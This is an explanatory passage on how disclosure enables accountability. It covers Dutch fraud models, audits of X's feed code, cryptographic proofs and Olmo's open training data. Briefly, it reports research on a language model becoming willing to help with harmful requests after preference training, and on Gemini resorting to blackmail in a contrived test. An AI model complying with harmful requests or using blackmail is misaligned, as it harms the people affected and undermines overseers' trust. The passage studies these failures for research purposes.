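The two Dutch cases do not show whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes, because Rotterdam scored existing recipients, Amsterdam scored new applicants, and nobody tried a black box on Amsterdam's pilot. Both models performed poorly, and both cities had trained them on past investigations that did not represent the people the models would score. Interpretability does not fix bad data, but it can make the effects easier to find. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam,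 thought it illegitimate to judge citizens by such predictions at all, an objection that interpretability does not address.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Officials often say that publishing a fraud model would teach people how to evade it. The Dutch government used this argument for SyRI, a national system that combined data from different agencies to find possible welfare fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the government kept the risk model secret even from parliament. A court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020 for violating the right to privacy and criticised the system's lack of transparency.

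Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly. Raising a credit score, for example, should require becoming a better borrower. That is a fair standard for designers, but real models don't always meet it, since a borrower can raise their score by asking for higher credit limits.

How much disclosure helps a cheat depends on whether they can change the inputs. In Rotterdam, being older lowered a recipient's score, but recipients could not change their age, and they did not write their caseworkers' comments. They could have sent the city fewer emails, which were also counted. The government published some examples of SyRI's warning signs, including a sharp rise in someone's bank balance and owning several garages and vehicles. A fraudster who read them might well have spread the money around. In Amsterdam, the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*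 entry lists the kinds of data that Smart Check used, such as addresses, housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. An applicant could lie about her assets, but that would be the offence the city was looking for, and investigators could check her answer against her bank statements.

Neither side offers measurements of whether disclosure leads to evasion. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report the government's fear of evasion but no evidence that disclosure had ever caused any, and Rudin replies with an argument about good design. Amsterdam's pilot was too short to show whether applicants would adapt. Rotterdam's disclosure could not show this either, because the city had already stopped using the model. The city declined to give the reporters details of the replacement it was developing. Opening only retired models avoids most of the risk of gaming, but it doesn't help people while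 a model is still flagging them. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, told Feathers that the big question was how to find out "before it's too late".

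## X's published recommendation code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a system that is still running, whereas Rotterdam had stopped using its model before reporters examined it. X's system fills the "For You" feed, the default page of posts users see when they open the app. When the company released the first version in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, quote this promise in an audit of the code. Most of the releases have fallen well short of it because they left out the numbers that determine the order of the posts.

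### How X orders the feed

X gathers possible posts, predicts how the user will react to each, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts. X (2026) describes the details in notes that accompanied the code in May 2026. A program called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix finds posts by other people. Phoenix turns the user's past likes, replies and other reactions into one list of numbers and each post into another, then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For a user with the list (2, 1), a post with (3, 0) gets 6 and a post with (0, 3) gets 3, so Phoenix ranks the first post higher.

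Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by people she has blocked. For each remaining post, a second part of Phoenix estimates the probability of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply and a report. This part is a neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's AI company xAI. The program combines the estimates in a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

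Unwelcome reactions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. The program then lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and picks the highest-scoring posts. Final filters remove deleted posts, spam and violent material.

The weighted sum is as simple as the bank's credit formula, but a reader needs the weights to use it. Suppose post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply, while post B has 0.05 and 0.02. If a like counts as 1, the scores depend on the value of a reply as follows:

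| Value of a reply | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 like | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | A |
| 10 likes | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | B |
| 27 likes | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 | 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59 | B |

Post B ranks above post A if the weight on a reply is more than five times the weight on a like. Someone who had all of X's code and its exact predictions, but not the weights, could not tell which post the user would see first.

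### What X has published since 2023

The March 2023 release contained code for training the ranking models, but not the trained models or the data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that publishing those would have violated users' privacy. He considered the weights the most important thing the company revealed. Engineers adjust them often and store them outside the code, so the company had to publish them separately.

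Accounts of those weights differ. Bekavac and Mayer report that a reply counted as much as 27 likes. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, written soon after the release, put a reply at 27 retweets and a retweet at two likes, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes. Narayanan noted that the company had already edited the file once, which may explain the difference.

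X substantially updated its 2023 code in July 2023 and September 2025, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that X never updated it. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines at once and brought Grok into the system. It listed 30 ranking weights but gave each a default value of zero, so anyone who ran the formula as published would get a score of zero for every post. X also left out the top-level build files that programmers would need to assemble the whole system.

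On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version within seven days, including the code for recommending advertisements, and to do the same every four weeks, with notes on the changes. On 20 January X opened a second repository containing a rewritten system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the repository had no weight values, trained model or advertising code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that auditing the system from such a release was "not really possible at all".

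X did not publish its four-weekly updates on schedule. Four were due by mid-May, but X had probably published two at most, because a copy of the repository that includes the 15 May update has only three sets of changes, counting the original release. The May version added code for placing advertisements and a small trained version of Phoenix, so people could finally run the steps from finding posts to ranking them. But the small model's predictions are not those of the model X uses, and the notes still gave the formula without the weights.

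X published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that it described as 10 to 15 times larger than the one before, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, lists them:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quotation or private message | 5 |
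| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply now had ten times the weight of a like, so post B would still come first. Some readers concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and on average a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. For a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234.

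The release also included hand-set rules. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75. An author's second post in a feed gets half its score, and later ones get a quarter. Another rule boosts new posts by little-known authors. X also published the code that trains and runs the full-size Phoenix, along with synthetic data for experiments. Training on this data will produce a working model that differs from the one X uses.

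X appears to have updated the code regularly since then. The best record of the changes is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, so it is weaker evidence than the audit. By his figures, the penalty for "not interested" has fallen slightly relative to the weight of a like, although he concludes that it has risen. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged. One "not interested" cancelled 86.4 likes in August and cancels 78.7 now.

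Mick also found that in November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that the code refers to a check for "copy link bait". X may have been responding to people exploiting the published weights, since copying a link had the largest positive weight. But people were writing posts to attract replies long before August, and X may have been taking precautions.

### Reading the code backwards

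Few researchers have audited a recommendation system by reading its code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, an audit of news apps, inspected source code. Their own audit covers X's older repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. They did not examine the repository that X opened in January 2026, because they had already begun their audit and X's help pages still pointed to the older one. Their findings do not cover the rewritten system or the August weights.

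The older repository has about 615,000 lines. One person would need about thirty years to read them at the speed that TrueAllele's co-founder gave the court in *Pickett*. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude to find definitions and trace references, then checked every claim about the code themselves. They started from the finished feed and worked backwards, which let them avoid reading most of the code.

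They began by using X's public statements to identify which components X considered live or recently changed. They then opened the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those components, setting aside any code that the running system could never reach. They traced every piece of information that a live component used until they found the code that produced it or reached something X had not released. Finally, they sorted each component into one of four classes.

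| Class | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The filter that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | A request to an outside program and the kind of answer it returns | The ranking model |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

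They illustrated the classes with a reply written by a paying subscriber and scored for someone who doesn't follow her. About 35 sources can supply such posts, but settings outside the code determine which sources run (class II). The reply must be less than 48 hours old (class I). Other programs supply the author's subscription status and, if X has switched this on, Grok's comments on the post (class III). A ranking model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts 15 reactions (class III), and the program combines these predictions using unpublished weights (class II). The default settings then multiply the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which reduces it to 56.25% of its original value. X can override both multipliers.

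Bekavac and Mayer say that without the reachability check, they would have made the serious mistake of treating old, unused rules as part of X's 2025 feed. X rebuilt the feed that year but left three of the 2023 pipelines in the repository, where nothing used them. These files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 code does not define, including the 17 reaction weights of the 2023 ranking model, filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and a rule that helped verified authors reach people who didn't follow them. A reader who only searched the code for suspicious rules could have accused X of using all of these in 2025.

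### Thirteen dead ends

The audit found 13 places where live code depends on something that X did not publish.

| Component | Missing from the release | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the main ranking model | The model, its inputs and its parameters | III |
| Phoenix, then an alternative to Navi | The model and the definitions of its reactions | III |
| Scores for shared interests | The services that supply them, and whether they are on | III |
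| Authors' reputation scores | Settings and data | II |
| Grok's annotations of posts | Grok's instructions, the model, and the program that stores its answers | III |
| Grok's labels | The full list and the definitions | IV |
| Grok's topic categories | The code number of each category | III |
| List of "evergreen" posts | Whatever selects them | IV |
| Index of "evergreen" videos | Whatever fills it | III |
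| Gold, gray and legacy badges | Whatever assigns them | IV |
| Row of videos in the feed | The whole program behind it | IV |
| The 30 ranking weights | The values X uses | II |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Whether each is on | II |

The missing pieces matter most for understanding paid reach. X sells the blue badge that Twitter once gave to notable accounts after checking who they were. The code from March 2023 explicitly multiplied a badge holder's score by 4 for the holder's followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect on reach depends on how users respond and what they do next. By 2025 the multipliers were gone, but the live code still sent the author's badge status to Navi. Navi's neural network may have learned to favour badge holders, disfavour them or ignore them,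 and nobody can tell which from the release.

"Evergreen" posts are harder to assess because the 2025 code doesn't define what makes a post evergreen. The code includes extra ways of finding these posts, all switched off by default. Being listed as evergreen could bring a post to more people. The 48-hour limit still applies to everything that goes through the main ranking, but the row of videos comes from an unpublished program that may have different rules.

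Some of the gaps in the published code are reasonable. Bekavac and Mayer accept that X has trade secrets, and that publishing every moderation threshold would help organised groups stay just below it. The August release filled probably the most important gap by including the weights. But those weights are for a rewritten system, and they can't show what the weights were in 2025.

### What Grok changed

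In 2023 the system detected abusive posts with purpose-built classifiers. The published code omitted their trained parameters but showed how some of them worked and what labels they could give. The 2025 code can instead attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, including ones for spam, violence, low quality and "slop". When X enables them, four filters use them to remove posts, and the ranking model takes them as inputs. The code shows what happens to a post after Grok labels it spam, but not what leads Grok to apply that label.

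One label gives a post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can count how many posts of each kind it showed a user and log the totals with their user ID, though this logging is off by default. Unpublished programs could read the log, so the audit could not establish what X does with it.

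Bekavac and Mayer add that publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would not fully solve the problem, because a language model may label the same post differently the next time it runs. But X stores and reuses each annotation, so an auditor could ask for a sample of the stored labels and check them against the posts. That would show how often Grok mislabels legitimate posts as spam, which its parameters alone would not show.

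### Experiments on what users see

Bekavac and Mayer cite four studies by other researchers who examined X's feed without its code. Twitter researchers Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of the seven countries they compared. Ye and colleagues (2025) used "sock puppets", fake accounts that record what the platform shows them, during the 2024 US presidential election and found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new accounts. In an observational study, Corsi (2024) found that the algorithm amplified posts from low-credibility sources. In a randomised experiment, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that ranking posts by expected reactions amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side.

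The randomised experiment gives the best evidence of causation because random assignment removes, on average, any differences between people who choose an algorithmic feed and people who don't. Researchers can also avoid this problem by giving sock puppet accounts identical histories, but these accounts may not behave like real users.

None of these studies can show which part of the system produced the result, but the code can help identify it. The scoring formula has no term for anger or hostility, but it can still promote arguments. Suppose post B has fewer likes than post A but more replies, and the replies come from people arguing with it. Once a reply is worth more than five likes, the formula scores post B higher. If Milli and colleagues' result comes from the weights, lowering the value of a reply should reduce the effect. X could test this on a random group of users.

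The right-leaning bias is harder to trace. The 2025 code did not use the political label in ranking, so the label probably did not cause the bias in that version, if X ran the code it published. The bias could still come from the choice of candidate posts, subscribers' badges or patterns that the ranking model learned. It could also have changed, because the studies and the releases concern different versions. Huszár and colleagues published their study before Musk bought the company, and X has since replaced most of the system they measured.

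Experiments and published code are therefore most useful together when they cover the same version of the system at the same time. Experiments can measure an effect whose cause isn't visible in the code, such as whatever Navi learned about badges. Researchers can use the code to choose which rules to test and to find rules that affect too few posts for an experiment to detect.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

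All conclusions from X's code assume that X runs the code it publishes. According to PPC Land, the January documentation calls the code "representative of the model used internally", apart from changes to make it work at scale. Even an accurate copy goes out of date quickly. In March 2023 Musk said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Mick could not find the switch that determines whether the new labels for reply-baiting take effect, and could only guess that it was on.

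In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review, and to let outside reviewers confirm that it matches the running system. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X let some researchers, whom it did not name, look at the August code before its release. X is also testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets selected users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility over the past month. Users can compare these labels with the published filters, though both come from X.

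Outsiders can test some of the published rules. If the code removes every post older than 48 hours and a sock puppet receives a three-day-old post, then either the published code is incomplete or X is running different code. But this only works for rules with clear consequences. Nobody could detect a change in the weight of a reply from 5 to 6 from a few feeds.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is not enough for accountability. Code alone rarely explains a decision, because the decision also depends on inputs and operating conditions outside the code, and outsiders can't confirm that the organisation runs the code it disclosed. A lottery illustrates both difficulties. The published program may draw winners fairly, but the operator could have run it repeatedly until a friend won. The same doubt would apply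 to BOSCO if the Spanish ministry handed over its code.

They also argued that publishing code is unnecessary, because an organisation can use cryptography to prove that it followed a fixed procedure without revealing the procedure. This requires a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

### Committing to a model without publishing it

A cryptographic commitment fixes a model at a certain date while keeping it secret. X would take the file containing its model and weights, add a long random number, and run both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. X would publish the fingerprint and keep the file and the random number secret.

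With a good hash function, nobody can work out the file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same fingerprint. If X later changed the weight of a reply from 5 to 6, the new file would have a completely different fingerprint. Without the random number, someone who knew everything except a few weights could work them out by trying likely values until the fingerprint matched.

If a regulator later asks to see the model, X can hand over the file and the random number in confidence, and the regulator can compute the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, X has not swapped in a model that looks better since publishing it. But X could still have published the fingerprint of one model and used another to build people's feeds.

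### Proving that a score came from that model

A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap. X would prove, without revealing the model, that it knows a file and a random number that produce the published fingerprint, and that the model in that file gives a given score for a given input.

To do so, X first breaks the calculation into small equations. Take post B, with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and suppose the secret weights are 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. Calling the weights a and b, the equations are

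u = 5a
v = 2b
score = u + v.

The correct values are u = 5, v = 20 and score = 25. The published fingerprint fixes a and b, so if X claims a score of 40, at least one equation must be false, whatever values it gives for u and v.

A real model would need an enormous number of equations, including those that calculate the fingerprint. Checking them one by one would be slow and would reveal the secret values. The verifier can instead check them all together. For each equation, subtract the right side from the left and call the result its error. An honest calculation has only zero errors. X commits to all its values, and only then does the verifier choose a random number z and ask for

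error 1 + error 2 × z + error 3 × z² + …

If every error is zero, this sum is zero for every z. If X claims 40 and leaves the other values as they were, the errors are 0, 0 and 15, and the sum is 15z², which is zero only when z is zero. With n equations and at least one error, fewer than n choices of z can make the sum zero. Cryptographers keep the number of choices finite by using arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number. With a billion equations and 10⁷⁰ choices of z, a false claim has less than one chance in 10⁶¹ of passing. Further commitments and random masking let the verifier check the sum without seeing the weights or the values in between.

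The proof would show that a specific model produced a score, but not that the model is fair. X could let a regulator examine the model in private and then prove to users that their scores came from it. The proof also would not show that the model's input was correct. If Grok wrongly labelled a post as spam, or X left the post out of the candidates, the user could miss it even if X ran the committed model correctly. X would have to commit to its labels and candidate lists too, and someone would have to check them.

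The main practical obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the score. X would have to commit to every step of the calculation, and even comparing two numbers may need many equations. Checking the finished proof can be quick. The 2025 system gathered about 1,700 posts for each feed. If a proof took ten minutes per post (an invented figure), a single machine would need almost twelve days to prove all the scores in one feed.

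Spot checks would need far fewer proofs. X could commit each day to a record of all the scores it had produced, and a regulator could then pick some at random and demand proofs only for those. If X had used a different model for 1% of its scores, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. X would also need to publish a new commitment whenever it changed the model or the weights, but that takes almost no work.

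### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

X published its code voluntarily. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, obliges platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language. The article does not require them to publish code. Bekavac and Mayer think X would probably have had to mention its evergreen channels in that description if it had switched them on.

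Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one recommendation option that is not based on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, including risks from the design of their recommendation systems. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of a system's logic. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data they need to study these risks. Article 40(4) does not mention source code or exclude it, so researchers who want code will have to argue for access.

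Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the dead ends as a list of requests. For paid reach, researchers could ask X to score matched posts twice, once with the author's badge and once without. This is the Rotterdam reporters' method of changing one characteristic at a time, and X could do it without handing over the ranking model. Researchers could also request the settings X actually uses, Grok's instructions, a sample of its stored labels, and a list of which parts of the published code are live. The request for matched scores seems the best, because it would measure the badge's effect even if nobody can explain how the model uses it.

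How well this works will depend on whether platforms cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, which concerned the misleading design of the blue badge, the public record of advertisements that the law requires, and researchers' access to data.

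## Olmo, a language model published with its code, weights and training data

X published the code for training its ranking model, but not the trained model or the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes all three for its Olmo language models. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots are language models trained further to answer people.

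In November 2025, Ai2's blog post *Olmo 3* introduced models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which the institute updated to Olmo 3.1 three weeks later. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post on the release, every Olmo model comes with its training data, code, training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented the family's newest release, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

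### One program, many models

The program that runs a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers using its own weights. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

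As in Rotterdam's fraud model, the result depends on numbers that are not in the code. The code doesn't mention France or Paris, but with the right weights the program completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and with random weights it produces nonsense. Ai2 saved 1,707 checkpoints of the Olmicro models, and for each size the same code runs both the first checkpoint, which has learned very little, and the finished model. The code does show, for example, how the computer chooses among likely tokens and whether it filters the text before or after the model runs.

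### Questions for the weights, the checkpoints and the tests

Someone with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given passage. Suppose a model continues a novel word for word for 50 tokens, and each correct token has a probability of 0.9. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A user with only a chat window would have to ask about 200 times, on average, to see it once. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of 200 books various models had memorised. The amount varied enormously, but in extreme cases a model could reproduce an entire book almost word for word. Such measurements can show some of what a model was trained on when its makers haven't published the data, although a book that the model can't recite may still have been included.

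Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a model acquired an ability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo 2 at different points in its training on false-belief questions, such as where someone will look for an object that another person moved while she was away. The model did no better than chance until it had seen 12.5% of its training data. Because the data was public, the researchers could also confirm that it did not contain the test questions, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

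Test scores depend on details that only the evaluation code shows. A program often marks a multiple-choice question by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, so some programs divide the logarithm of each answer's probability by the number of letters in the answer. For the question "What doesn't eliminate waste?", the logarithms might be −6 for "robots", the right answer, and −8.1 for "mushrooms". The program would mark the model right without the division but wrong with it, because "robots" would get −6/6 = −1 and "mushrooms" would get −8.1/9 = −0.9, which is higher.

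Ai2 ran its tests on Olmicro and 37 other models. The largest Olmicro averaged 56.5, and SmolLM3 3B, a model of similar size, averaged 56.7. A choice like this could reverse a gap that small. Ai2 also fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and used it to predict the largest one's score to within 0.3 points.

### Preference data and harmful requests

After a model has learned to predict text, its makers often train it on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. This training made Olmo 3 more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when someone asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work, investigated this side effect using the pairs Ai2 had published.

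According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of Olmo's tendency to comply with harmful requests to training pairs in which the preferred response went along with such a request and the rejected one discouraged an answer. The researchers could then change those pairs and measure the effect. With the weights alone, they could have found that Olmo complied too often, but not which examples caused it. They also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a change they were unlikely to have thought to test for.

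### How OLMoTrace searches the training text

Ai2's OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for the words in its output. For one version of Olmo 2, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Reading all of it for every answer would take too long, so the system uses an index.

Suppose the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat". Starting at each word in turn and reading to the end gives six strings, which the index keeps in alphabetical order:

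```
cat sat on the mat
mat
on the mat
sat on the mat
the cat sat on the mat
the mat
```

If a model writes "the cat slept", that phrase belongs between the last two lines. Strings with the same beginning are next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. Here it is "the cat", shared with the upper line, since the lower line shares only "the". To find the right place, the computer compares the phrase with the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that place, and repeats. In a single list of 4.6 trillion entries, this would take about 42 comparisons.

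OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. Starting from each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training text. It ignores runs that continue past the end of a sentence, start or stop in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. For each run, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, so long runs and unusual words get low numbers. From an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps the 23 lowest.
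3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight, and highlights the matches.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a short biography of Celine Dion as an example. The matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", and a user can open the documents to see who wrote them and judge whether to believe the author.

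### A match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds did not necessarily cause Olmo's answer and are not evidence that it is true. In one of their examples, Olmo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, which ends in "= 210", word for word in the training data. Olmo may have memorised that line, but it would also have written the same line if it had learned the method from other problems, because the calculation has only one right result.

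The search can also miss text that influenced the model's output. A model may learn a fact from a hundred articles and express it in words that none of them used. Code is particularly difficult to match because programmers can rename a variable without changing what a program does, and each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short extracts, but on extracts of more than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

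### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates can link a training document to an answer even when the two share no words. Each document changes the weights a little during training, and the probability of an answer depends on the weights, so researchers can combine these effects to estimate how much the document raised or lowered that probability.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The score of the right answer rises by 4 for every unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for every unit added to the second. Training on document A adds 0.02 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second, which changes the score by 4 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.07. Training on document B subtracts 0.01 from the first weight and adds 0.02 to the second, which changes the score by 4 × (−0.01) − 1 × 0.02 = −0.06. Document A therefore raised the right answer's score and document B lowered it, regardless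 of the words they contain.

These lists of changes cover billions of weights, so researchers have to compress them before comparing them. Researchers also usually calculate the lists from a finished model, although a document may help at one stage of training and do harm at another.

The largest such study of Olmo 3 is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026). They sampled 5.68 million of the model's 1.26 billion distinct training documents and estimated how much each had influenced Olmo 3's answers on four tests. Because estimates for single documents are unreliable, they averaged them within each of 576 categories, such as question-and-answer pages about social life. The project took about 37,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, or more than four years on a single chip.

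Answers to the test about people's feelings and motives drew on pages about literature and social life and on customer-support pages, while answers to the other three tests, on science and factual knowledge, drew more on technical documentation. The strongest category for the social test was customer-support pages about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average. This has no obvious reason, and such an extreme result may come from the method.

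The researchers checked their estimates by training the model to forget the most influential documents on a topic, then comparing the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the influential documents clearly did more damage on the social test. The difference was weak on a second test and absent on a third, and on the fourth, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage. The estimates deserve some trust on social reasoning and little on the other subjects. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes only the successful check.

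An earlier influence study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared simple mathematical problems with factual questions in models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. According to Matlin and colleagues' summary of this research, factual answers tend to rely on fewer documents than reasoning does. Looking for a single source therefore makes more sense for a fact, such as Celine Dion's birthplace, than for a calculation.

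### Retraining on altered data

The most direct way to find out whether certain documents affected a model is to retrain it without them. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this for short stretches of Olmo 2's training in *Rewriting History* (2025). They needed a starting checkpoint, the training code, the documents in their original order, and the optimizer state, the training program's running record of recent adjustments.

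In one experiment, researchers took science questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to answer during a particular stretch of training. They searched the documents from that stretch for words in the questions and answers, ranking matches with the same kind of score that OLMoTrace uses. They then replaced the best matches with unrelated documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy on these questions was 50.6%, compared with 80.6% after retraining on the original documents. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 25%. When the researchers introduced matching documents early, accuracy on questions that the model normally learned later rose from 11.9% to 59.4%.

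Word matching therefore finds some, but not all, of the documents that matter. The experiments covered only an early part of training, when the model was learning fastest, so the same documents might matter less later.

Leaving examples out of the training data does not always remove a habit from a model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared Google's Gemini with Olmo. Gemini had some odd habits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For certain small sets of training prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed these habits, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers still do not know which examples, or which features of them, pass the habits on.

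Retraining also can't fully prove that a model came from the data its makers published. Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results each time they repeated an identical training run, which they attribute to how the work is split among many chips. An auditor who retrained Olmo would get a similar model but not an identical file. She could still check a short stretch of training between two checkpoints for large discrepancies. This is practical for a small model. Training the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, and its files include the full training state, according to Ai2's *Olmicro*.

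### Weights-only and closed models

Most developers publish much less than Ai2. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most models described as open source come only with weights, while the data and training process stay private. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) found that DeepSeek had released the weights and some code for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known example, under a permissive licence, but not the training data. The makers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, let people use the models but keep the weights private.

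| What an outsider can do | Closed | Weights only | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit text and read the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate the probability of any passage | Only if the company allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and alter the internal calculation | No | Yes | Yes |
| See when an ability appeared | No | No | Yes |
| Search the training text | No | No | Yes |
| Retrain on altered data | No | No | Yes |

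People who download a model's weights and run it themselves know which model produced the output, a question that X's code left open. The model's makers also can't secretly change that copy. Users of a closed model have to take the company's word for both. But with weights alone, researchers can only describe a model's behaviour and study the calculation behind it, not trace the behaviour to its source. Matlin and colleagues therefore consider weights-only models unsuitable for their kind of study.

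### Does open-source AI have to include the data?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that reviews software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share it, and its makers must release its parameters and the complete code for training and running it. They must also give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and say where others can get any data that is public or for sale. They do not have to release the data itself, although Sapkota and colleagues describe the definition as requiring access to it.

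Some free-software advocates objected that training data plays the same role for a learned model as source code does for an ordinary program, so nobody can really study or rebuild the model without it. Defenders of the definition replied that developers may be allowed to train on data they can't republish, such as medical records or copyrighted pages. If the definition required developers to publish their training data, a hospital's model would not qualify even if the hospital shared everything it legally could.

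The research on Olmo supports the critics when the goal is to study a model. A description of the dataset would not have been enough, because OLMoTrace searches the training data itself and Goodfire needed the individual responses. A substantially equivalent system would not have helped either, because both examined the data behind one particular model. The definition does require enough for people who only want to use or adapt a model.

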